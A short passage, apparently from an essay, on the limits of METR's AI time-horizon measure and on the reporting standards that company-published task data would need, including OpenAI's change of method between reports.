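No method can settle whether equal steps in the horizon are equal steps in capability, because no extra data would give the horizon a fixed relation to capability. METR can only limit its claims to how fast the horizon grows, not how fast AI improves in general. Lewis would rather watch economic measures, such as what people pay for a better model, which are at least meaningful in themselves.

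Company records are the most direct evidence on real work, and they need the same discipline as METR's chart. According to Naam, OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. It also estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and its researchers decide which tasks to hand over. OpenAI says AI companies should be required to publish such figures. That requirement would be more useful if it also specified how companies estimate task length, what counts as success, and which success rates they report.
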